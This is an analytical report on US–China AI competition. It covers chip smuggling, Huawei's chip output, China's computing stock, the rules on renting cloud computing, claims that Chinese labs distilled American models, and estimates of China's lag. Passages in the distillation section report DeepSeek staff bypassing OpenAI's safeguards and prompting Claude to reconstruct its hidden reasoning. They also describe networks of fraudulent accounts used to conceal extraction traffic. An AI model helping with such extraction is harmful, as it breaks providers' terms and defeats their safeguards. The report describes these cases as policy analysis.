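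New cases suggest that investigators had missed some large schemes. In October 2026 federal authorities arrested the owner of a Californian technology company over more than $300 million of servers allegedly smuggled to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. At about $31,000 a chip, that would be nearly 10,000 chips. In November a Chinese national faced charges over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Any of these shipments made in 2024 or 2025 belong to the undetected part of Epoch AI's estimate. The cases support its assumption of a detection rate well below 100%, but they are too few to show whether the true rate is closer to 10% or 60%.

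## Huawei's output and China's total stock of computing power

Smuggled chips would matter less if China could make enough of its own. Most of its domestic supply comes from the telecommunications company Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. American estimates of how many Ascends Huawei made in 2025 differ by a factor of four. People have used high estimates to argue both for selling American chips to China and for tighter controls.

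### How many Ascend chips?

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. He was responding to lawmakers who feared that China was gaining ground, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). The low figure implied that his bureau's controls were working. But he warned against "a false sense of security" and said China was catching up quickly, as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*.

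Three months later, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". They estimated that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs, its best chip at the time. If they were right about 2024, Kessler's figure implied a fall of about 60%.

| Estimate | Date | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 |
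|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | June 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | About 300,000 without more foreign memory |
| Huawei's plan, as reported by Bloomberg | Autumn 2025 | About 300,000 (910C only) | About 600,000 (910C only) |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI later arrived at almost the same number for 2025, but it takes some of its data from SemiAnalysis, the firm where Patel and colleagues work. Bloomberg's reporting suggests a lower figure. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* summarised a plan to double 910C output to about 600,000 in 2026, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. That is less than half the SemiAnalysis figure for the same chip, but still well above Kessler's limit, even without Huawei's other models. Kessler's figure was too low as an estimate of Huawei's total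 output, though he may have meant only chips made entirely in China, which he did not specify in his published remarks.

Some reports count dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, instead of finished chips. Each 910C contains two dies, so Bloomberg's figure of up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026 corresponds to at most 800,000 910Cs.

### Silicon from SMIC and TSMC

Huawei designs its chips and relies mainly on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to manufacture them. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, and many of its large dies have defects. If defects fall at random across a silicon wafer, the yield depends on the size of the dies:

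yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip with an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. The formula gives about 18% for the 910C's roughly 665 mm² dies and 35% for the 400 mm² dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. These yields are calculated rather than measured, but they explain why Huawei moved to smaller dies.

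Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, and wrote that it could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. A standard wafer holds about 80 dies of the 910C's size, so 45,000 wafers a month would hold about 43 million a year. At an 18% yield, fewer than 8 million would work. SMIC would need a yield of about 46% to reach 20 million, or about 26% with the 80,000 wafers a month that they forecast for 2027. They also wrote that 20,000 wafers a month could produce "millions" of dies a month, which is impossible because that many wafers hold only about 1.6 million dies of this size.

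At first Huawei got dies from TSMC as well as SMIC. Patel and colleagues estimated that it had obtained more than 2.9 million TSMC dies in violation of export controls. It bought them through another company, Sophgo, and Epoch AI puts the value of the wafers at about $500 million. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, the dies would be enough for 800,000 of the older, single-die 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs.

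The research firm TechInsights took apart some 910Cs and found TSMC dies and older memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, as Particle.news and Notebookcheck reported. The Korean companies said they had stopped selling to Huawei after the United States tightened its controls in 2020, but Huawei could have bought the parts through intermediaries. The teardown confirms that Huawei was using foreign parts, though a few opened chips cannot show how many more it had in storage. The estimate of 2.9 million dies is plausible, but much less public evidence supports it.

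### The memory shortage

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another beside the processor. The US announced controls on HBM sales to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimated that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks between those dates, and that China acquired 13 million in all. A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

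Epoch AI used the same total to estimate how many stacks were left for 2026. It assumed that Huawei had received 80% of them, or 10.4 million. Production through 2025 would have used about 7.6 million, including those lost when Huawei's suppliers joined the memory to the processors. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, allowing for similar losses. If Huawei had received 70% instead, the remainder would be enough for only about 150,000.

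SemiAnalysis expected these stocks to run out by the end of 2025. It forecast that Huawei's output would fall to about 300,000 in 2026 unless Huawei obtained more foreign memory, because CXMT, China's main memory maker, could produce only about 2 million HBM stacks. It considered slower types of memory unsuitable for the leading language models.

Huawei used slower memory anyway. One version of its new chip, the Ascend 950PR, appears to have no HBM and has half the 910C's memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. Huawei sells it mainly for "prefill", the stage at which a model reads a user's request. This stage involves a great deal of calculation but relatively little movement of data. The 950DT version has faster memory for writing the answer. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 includes four groups of chips:

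| Chip | Number | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

If these figures are roughly right, the forecast that total output would fall was wrong, but SemiAnalysis correctly identified HBM as the main limit. Its forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 chips with Chinese HBM was also close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000. However, Epoch AI's figure for the 950PR comes from a report of what Huawei planned to ship, not a count of finished chips.

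Counting Ascend chips also makes Huawei's progress look faster than it was. Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million chips into 880,000 H100e, which implies that a 910C is worth about 0.8 H100e and an Ascend 950 about 0.5. At those rates, the 805,000 chips that SemiAnalysis estimated for 2025 come to about 580,000 H100e. The number of chips would nearly double in 2026, but total computing power would rise by only about half. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 23 million H100e in 2026, roughly 25 times as much as Huawei.

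The source of Huawei's HBM is still unclear. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping chips with HBM from a supplier it had not named. CXMT may be making more than is publicly known, or Huawei may have more stockpiled or smuggled memory than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI estimated smuggled HBM from unusual rises in revenue at two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, and called the result highly speculative. In *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, Peddie (2026) reported that Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand.

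### The argument over selling chips to China

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks of the White House argued that American sales would keep Huawei from gaining customers. A high estimate of Huawei's output helps this argument, because if Huawei can soon supply the whole Chinese market, banning those sales would cost Nvidia money without depriving China of computing power.

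Sacks said on 10 June 2025, two days before Kessler's testimony, that China was only three to six months behind in AI. The White House later said he had meant AI models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. The chip estimate was still optimistic about Huawei. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 950, released in 2026, does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

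Complete systems are better evidence that Huawei is close to Nvidia. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips into one fast network, while a standard Nvidia Blackwell rack joins 72 chips. At the conversion rates above, the Huawei system has about 300 H100e and a rack of B200s has about 180. But the Huawei system takes up 16 racks and uses more than five times as many chips. Huawei could build a few of these systems and still be unable to supply the whole country.

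Bloomberg reported that before President Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, officials considered CloudMatrix and concluded that Huawei could make a few million 910Cs in 2026. This was at least ten times Kessler's upper limit for 2025. Later estimates are lower. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000 910Cs in 2026, and 1.5 million Ascend chips of all kinds.

SemiAnalysis drew the opposite conclusion from a high estimate of Chinese factories' future capacity. Patel and colleagues warned that SMIC would have enough capacity for millions of Ascend chips and that CXMT was expanding quickly. They wanted Washington to restrict sales to CXMT, control more parts for chipmaking tools, and persuade Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea to enforce similar limits. They also opposed selling Blackwell chips to China, arguing that the chips would help Chinese AI companies through a memory shortage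 without weakening Beijing's determination to become self-sufficient.

Other opponents of sales stressed how weak Huawei was. The House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to the commerce secretary in December about H200 sales and cited the foreign parts in Huawei's chips as a sign of weakness. David Feith, a former White House official, told Congress in June 2026 that Huawei would probably produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing power as the United States that year. He was quoting the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which estimated Huawei's output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents.

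At about 2.5 H100e per B300, that range would be 155,000 to 400,000 H100e, less than half of Epoch AI's 880,000. The choice of unit may explain much of the difference. An Ascend 950 is worth only about 0.15 of a B300 if chips are compared by the number of 4-bit calculations they perform, a method that favours newer Nvidia chips. On that measure, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would come to about 160,000 B300-equivalents. Both organisations conclude that Huawei is far behind.

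Some claims about how little Huawei could produce were also exaggerated. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argued that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. But a hundredfold increase on Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would be 88 million H100e, close to what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. The council's claim that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make until 2028 or 2029 is better supported. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would reach only about 1 million H100e a year by 2028 if it relied on Chinese HBM alone. Nvidia has so far delivered far fewer than 3 million H200s to China.

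The Institute for Progress argued that American chip sales to China would do little to slow Huawei, because Huawei couldn't make enough chips to meet demand and Beijing would reserve some of the market for Chinese suppliers. Events so far support both points. Huawei has admitted that it is short of supply, and Beijing limited imports of H200s after Washington allowed their sale.

The case for sales is stronger over a longer period. Epoch AI considers Huawei's software years behind Nvidia's, but notes that Chinese AI companies could help improve it by using Ascend chips and reporting faults. They would have less reason to do this if they could buy more Nvidia chips. Sales might therefore slow improvements to Huawei's software but give Chinese companies more computing power in the meantime.

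### China's total at the end of 2025

China's total stock can be estimated from Epoch AI's report on smuggling. Publicly alleged diversions came to almost 300,000 H100e, about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself, so legal and domestic supply was about 1.2 million H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling, 660,000 H100e, was about 3% of the world's stock, so the world had about 22 million. The totals below all derive from these rounded figures.

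| End of 2025 | Low end of smuggling range | Median | High end of smuggling range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and domestic supply | 1.2 million H100e | 1.2 million H100e | 1.2 million H100e |
| Smuggled chips | 0.3 million H100e | 0.7 million H100e | 1.6 million H100e |
| China's total | 1.5 million H100e | 1.9 million H100e | 2.8 million H100e |
| Share of world stock | 7% | 8–9% | 13% |

The middle estimate is consistent with Epoch AI's separate data on chip ownership. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. The same work put Google's share at about 25%, or 5 million H100e, which implies a world stock of about 20 million. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100e raises China's share to between 8% and 9%.

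In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production to make another estimate, summarised in its *Geopolitics of AI*. It estimated that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in China and 72% in the United States. China's share falls between the median and the high end of the table, but the estimate covers a somewhat different period and counts chips by location instead of by owner.

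Trade data also offer some evidence of large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At about $31,000 each, that would be roughly 100,000 chips. However, countries' trade records can also differ for innocent reasons.

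Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* total for its "China" category includes Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, but not those from smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon. In its report on Huawei, Epoch AI assumes that the company makes about 80% of China's domestic AI computing power. At that share, the smaller companies would have added about 140,000 H100e in 2025, too little to change the total much.

A national total also doesn't show how many chips a company can use together to train one model. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates, partly from satellite images of cooling equipment, that a $6.4 billion Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips. That is 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. By November 2026, Colossus 2 had nearly as much computing power as all the chips China had legally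 bought or made by the end of 2025.

### Computing power rented abroad

Chinese companies can train models on chips they rent in other countries. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained its Seed models on a cloud service in the United States and could rent Blackwell chips from Oracle and Google, according to Patel and colleagues. Renting chips this way was generally legal, and Epoch AI's totals for China don't include them.

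*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that American companies sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips between 2022 and 2025, of which about 9 million were available to rent. Most of those 9 million served other customers, so the number is an upper limit on what Chinese companies rented. But even a tenth of it, 900,000 H100e, would increase the computing power available to Chinese companies by almost half. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much they rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot enforce its rules without this information, and proposes requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

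Patel and colleagues thought renting was less risky for the United States than selling chips to China, because inspectors could visit a data centre in Malaysia more easily than one in China and Washington could cut off access. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres to get around limits on chip sales. The bureau attributed the rule's wording to the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS 2026).

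The rule took effect on 19 November. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced American chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to firms headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). They also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States. The rule's effect will depend partly on how many licences the Commerce Department grants.

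*The Business Times* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. This suggests that rented chips are important to at least one leading Chinese laboratory. But Moonshot may have a reason to overstate the effect, because a severe shortage would strengthen its case for Beijing to let it import more Nvidia chips. The timing of its next releases will test the forecast only if outsiders can learn how much computing power it continued to rent.

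## The claim that Chinese models are copied from American ones

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China wrote in a joint report that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". They were referring to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Select Committee had gone further in an earlier report, writing that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without foreign hardware and "model capabilities stolen from American AI labs".

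The claim makes China look both weaker and more threatening. If Chinese developers copy much of what their models can do, their own research is less impressive than their test scores suggest. But it would also mean that American companies are losing a great deal to theft, and that a rival might copy each new model soon after its release. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made both points in an April 2026 memo. Lawfare quotes him accusing groups based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he also wrote that developers who relied on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models.

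People also draw opposite conclusions about export controls. Anthropic argued in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that many people had wrongly taken China's rapid progress as evidence that the controls were failing. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) that distillation could make the controls less effective, because Chinese developers can draw on American models' abilities.

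### How distillation works

A developer sends thousands or millions of questions to a stronger model through an API, a paid connection that lets software use the model automatically. The developer saves the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to predict the rest, one token at a time. This training is called supervised fine-tuning. The developer can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's answers or invent new tasks for it to practise on.

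An API does not give customers the model's parameters. It also doesn't reveal the probability the model assigned to every possible next token, which the original 2015 method of distillation required. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, made this point in the Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Several American companies also hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic wrote that DeepSeek tried to get around this by asking Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer.

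Distillation also cannot replace large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes and failures. The model has to make these attempts itself, and Lambert wrote that generating them takes most of the computing power. So a Chinese company that distils Claude still needs many chips to train a leading model.

Distillation leaves traces because an API provider can record the account, payment method, internet address and time of each request. Tens of thousands of variations on a question about data analysis stand out when they come from hundreds of coordinated accounts, even if each one looks ordinary by itself. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers use resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests to hide them.

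These records can show who probably received the answers, but not whether a company trained a model on them. A watermark might reveal such training. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes rewriting a model's reasoning so that any model trained on it would carry a hidden signature. The researchers could detect the signature with almost no false alarms.

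### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

Axios reported on 29 January 2025, nine days after R1's release, that OpenAI believed DeepSeek might have "inappropriately" used its models' output. David Sacks of the White House said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (WYSU, 2026), but he did not present any. By April 2025, OpenAI had told the House Select Committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract reasoning. It also said they had used its models to grade answers and filter training data, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat*.

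OpenAI gave more detail in a memo to the committee on 12 February 2026 and also released the memo to the public, according to FDD (2026). In a passage quoted by The Sunday Guardian, OpenAI said it had seen accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" reach its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from. Outsiders cannot check the link to DeepSeek without OpenAI's account records.

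On 23 February, Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | How Anthropic identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive topics | Traced accounts to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, computer use, vision | Matched request data to senior employees' public profiles |
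| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Request data, infrastructure and the timing of MiniMax's product plans |

DeepSeek, the best-known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Anthropic's most striking evidence was that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Such a quick shift is hard to explain as ordinary use by individual programmers.

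Anthropic described its methods and gave examples, but it did not publish the account records or the amount of text in the exchanges. Lambert noted that Anthropic also hadn't said whether the companies used its API, chat app or coding tool. Some of the traffic might have been ordinary programming, which would also break Anthropic's rules on use from China. Anthropic said the pattern was clearly different from normal use and that other companies in the industry had seen some of the same activity. Anthropic has a stake in the dispute, so outside confirmation would be valuable.

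In June 2026 Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba, over a campaign it said ran from 22 April to 5 June (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). The alleged campaign involved about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026).

### The federal findings behind the House report

The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) explained that the House investigation was mainly about American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. For the claim about extraction, they relied at least partly on federal investigations, and they cited a joint advisory that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published on 8 September. Their report also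 has a classified annex, so they may have evidence that the public cannot see.

US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. They listed the models each company had targeted and how it had hidden its requests. They also wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that this was an inference and that the agencies had offered no direct evidence of state direction.

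The case against DeepSeek seems to conflict with the models' release dates. According to SecureWorld, the agencies wrote that distillation had contributed to the training of V3 and R1, and they listed Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the targets. But V3 and R1 were both out by January 2025, before any of those American models. Of the models on the list, only the GPT-4 variants could have helped train the original V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant the updated versions that DeepSeek released later in 2025, but it was the originals that alarmed Washington and investors.

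The agencies also called V3's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it left out the "true cost" of distilled data. The figure did leave it out, but buying the text would have cost little, far less than the research that had made the American models good enough to copy. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) listed Anthropic's Fable at $50 per million output tokens. Even at that price, 10 billion tokens would cost $500,000.

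The timing is also disputed for Moonshot's Kimi K3. On 22 July 2026 Kratsios accused Moonshot of using distillation to develop K3, writing, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable," according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). The agencies repeated the charge in September. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert thought that Fable 5 had probably come out too late to affect K3, though it could help later models.

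### Chinese denials and published methods

China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. After the September advisory, an embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. In 2025, DeepSeek had told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 was not trained on reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the underlying model's training data included web pages, some of which contained AI-generated text.

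Chinese researchers' papers contradict the ministry's denial. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material for smaller Qwen models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* also found papers on making distillation harder to detect. These papers don't show how much of a leading commercial model came from American models' answers.

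Other published work shows that Chinese developers can make large gains without copying answers. Reinforcement learning alone raised R1-Zero's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Other groups later obtained similar but smaller gains with open models. American models may still have contributed indirectly, because R1-Zero started from V3, which had already been trained on AI-generated text.

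American companies distil other companies' models too. Thinking Machines, an American startup, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce some of the early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune. In July 2026 Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and the AI platform Hugging Face urged policymakers not to confuse distillation with unauthorised access to data. Nvidia has a stake in Chinese sales, but the distinction is reasonable. Distillation is not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to train competitors. Its popularity does not excuse using fraudulent accounts, but it does mean that distillation explains less of the difference between Chinese and American companies than it would if only Chinese companies used it.

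### How much distillation adds

Anthropic counted exchanges rather than tokens, so Lambert had to guess the amount of text. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange gives 150 billion to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. Distilled answers are mostly used in fine-tuning, which needs far less data than pre-training. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion tokens, so the two companies may have collected 8 to 20 times as much, though their total is only 1% to 3% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pre-train V3. The useful amount could be much smaller, because coding tools often resend the same conversation with each request.

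Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. If each contained about 10,000 to 27,000 tokens, the total would be about 1.5 to 4 billion. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) noted that around 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. A small volume can therefore have a large effect if the examples are good, though many of DeepSeek's requests were for grading or for politically safe answers.

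In an experiment reported in the first version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning alone and fine-tuned another on answers produced with R1.

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
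| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, by about 3 to 26 percentage points. But the conditions were unusually favourable to distillation, because DeepSeek was training a much smaller model and had R1's full reasoning, whereas American companies often hide their models' reasoning.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small American model, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on reasoning from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3%. On the harder MATH test, the model scored 12% to 16% with the reasoning and 11% without it. The GSM8K result probably exaggerates how much mathematics the model learned. Meta's own fine-tuned version scores about 78%, which suggests that the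 original model already had much of the ability but failed to set out its answers properly.

Epoch AI reviewed several kinds of evidence, which it called "patchy", and concluded that distillation might let a company match a model's broad abilities with several times less computing power. It doubted that the saving was as much as tenfold, which is roughly the disadvantage in computing power that some Chinese companies face. It also warned that distilled models may do well on particular tests but worse in general.

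### Does copying explain most of China's progress?

The claim that Chinese developers have distilled American models has held up. Some developers described doing so in their own papers, and Anthropic's evidence about MiniMax is specific and hard to explain otherwise. The evidence that DeepSeek did so is weaker for the original V3 and R1 than for the company's later activity.

The claim that distillation helped has also held up, though no one has published a measurement of how much it improved any of the accused companies' leading models. Even Lambert, who thinks distillation's importance is exaggerated, wrote that the amount of data MiniMax and Moonshot obtained could "meaningfully improve" fine-tuning.

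The published evidence leans against the claim that distillation accounts for most of China's progress, but the question is undecided. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, crediting engineering, algorithms, data and model design as well. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) calls distillation "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress. Beren works at an American AI company that also uses distillation, so he has some reason to defend it.

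The official's claim about the gap is more plausible than the committees' claim about progress. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training, which Chinese companies do themselves. But if a company has a tenth of its rival's computing power and distillation makes that power three times as effective, its shortfall drops from tenfold to about 3.3-fold, which closes nearly half the gap on a logarithmic scale. A fivefold gain would close about 70% of the gap. Distillation could therefore explain much of how a company with few chips keeps up, even if most of its model's ability comes from its own training.

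Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicted that if American developers managed to stop distillation, the setback would be temporary and would hurt independent laboratories most. Large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi would lose less because they have valuable data of their own.

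## How many months behind

Whether or not copying helped them, Chinese developers have stayed closer to American ones than many experts expected in 2023. Since then, public estimates of the American lead have ranged from three years to nothing, both because the lead shrank and because people measured it in different ways. A capability lag is the time between an American model reaching a level of ability and a Chinese model reaching it. A score gap is the difference between the best American and best Chinese test scores on one date. In 2026, careful analysts put China's capability lag at about eight months and the score gap at about 3%.

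### Spoken estimates from 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many others signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, opposed a pause "because it will simply benefit China", according to Prakash's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause* (2023). That May, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman warned the Senate that regulation could slow American companies and help China. Alexandr Wang, then of Scale AI, called the American position "relatively precarious".

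In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) called these fears overblown. They concluded that China trailed by "years, not months", after Chinese researchers told them that the country's language models were at least two or three years behind. Baidu had launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with only prerecorded examples, and users later found that it stumbled on basic mathematics and translation. Of the Chinese language models whose chips they could identify, 17 used Nvidia's and only three used Chinese ones. They argued that the United States could therefore regulate AI without losing its lead. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee in September that the lead "should endure".

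Later measurements support the direction of these claims more than their size. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American companies built every model that led the index from 2023 to the end of 2025, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The American lead lasted, as Ding predicted, but two or three years is about double the longest lag Epoch AI found.

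Those figures also help to judge Schmidt's warning about a pause. If Chinese developers had kept up their pace, a six-month American pause would have cut a 14-month lead to eight months, which would have benefited China without letting it catch up. The same pause would have cut a seven-month lead to one month.

Schmidt's own estimates changed sharply. In May 2024 he said the United States was ahead by "two or three years probably", which he called "an eternity" (CEOInterviews, *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*). On 18 November 2024, the day before the USCC called for a Manhattan Project, he told a Harvard audience that the United States was falling behind China. He credited Chinese subsidies, plentiful electricity and domestically made chips (Mao and Patel, 2024, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development*). In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric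 Schmidt on AI competition*, he said of his earlier estimate, "I'm now wrong". He named Alibaba's Qwen as one of the models that had changed his mind, and described China as level or "very close behind".

One way to measure a lag is to find the American models that score just below and just above a Chinese model, then count how many months before it each came out. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scores 139.3 on Epoch AI's index. In Epoch AI's record of leading models, that falls between OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024 (136.6), and its o1, released that December (142.7). That puts R1 between one and four months behind. Schmidt's "very close behind" has proved accurate, but his Harvard claim that the United States was trailing has proved wrong.

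On 28 January 2025 David Sacks of the White House told Fox News that the United States had "somewhere between a three and six month lead". In Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, he reasoned that R1 was comparable to o1, which he said had come out about four months earlier. OpenAI had released only a preview of o1 and the smaller o1-mini at that point, and it released the full o1 about a month before R1 appeared. His range was still reasonable, because R1 scored below the full o1 on Epoch AI's index.

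Sacks repeated the range that June and warned that too much regulation could damage American innovation (Alper, 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*). The Japan Times quoted him as saying that people had thought Chinese models were "years behind" until DeepSeek's breakthrough. The lag had probably grown by June. An updated R1, released in May, scored 141.8, still slightly below o1, which was by then more than five months old.

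| Date | Estimate | Lag on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding: at least two or three years | 14 months at most |
| May 2024 | Schmidt: two or three years | 14 months at most |
| November 2024 | Schmidt: the United States is falling behind | China one to four months behind (R1, January 2025) |
| January 2025 | Sacks: three to six months | One to four months (R1) |
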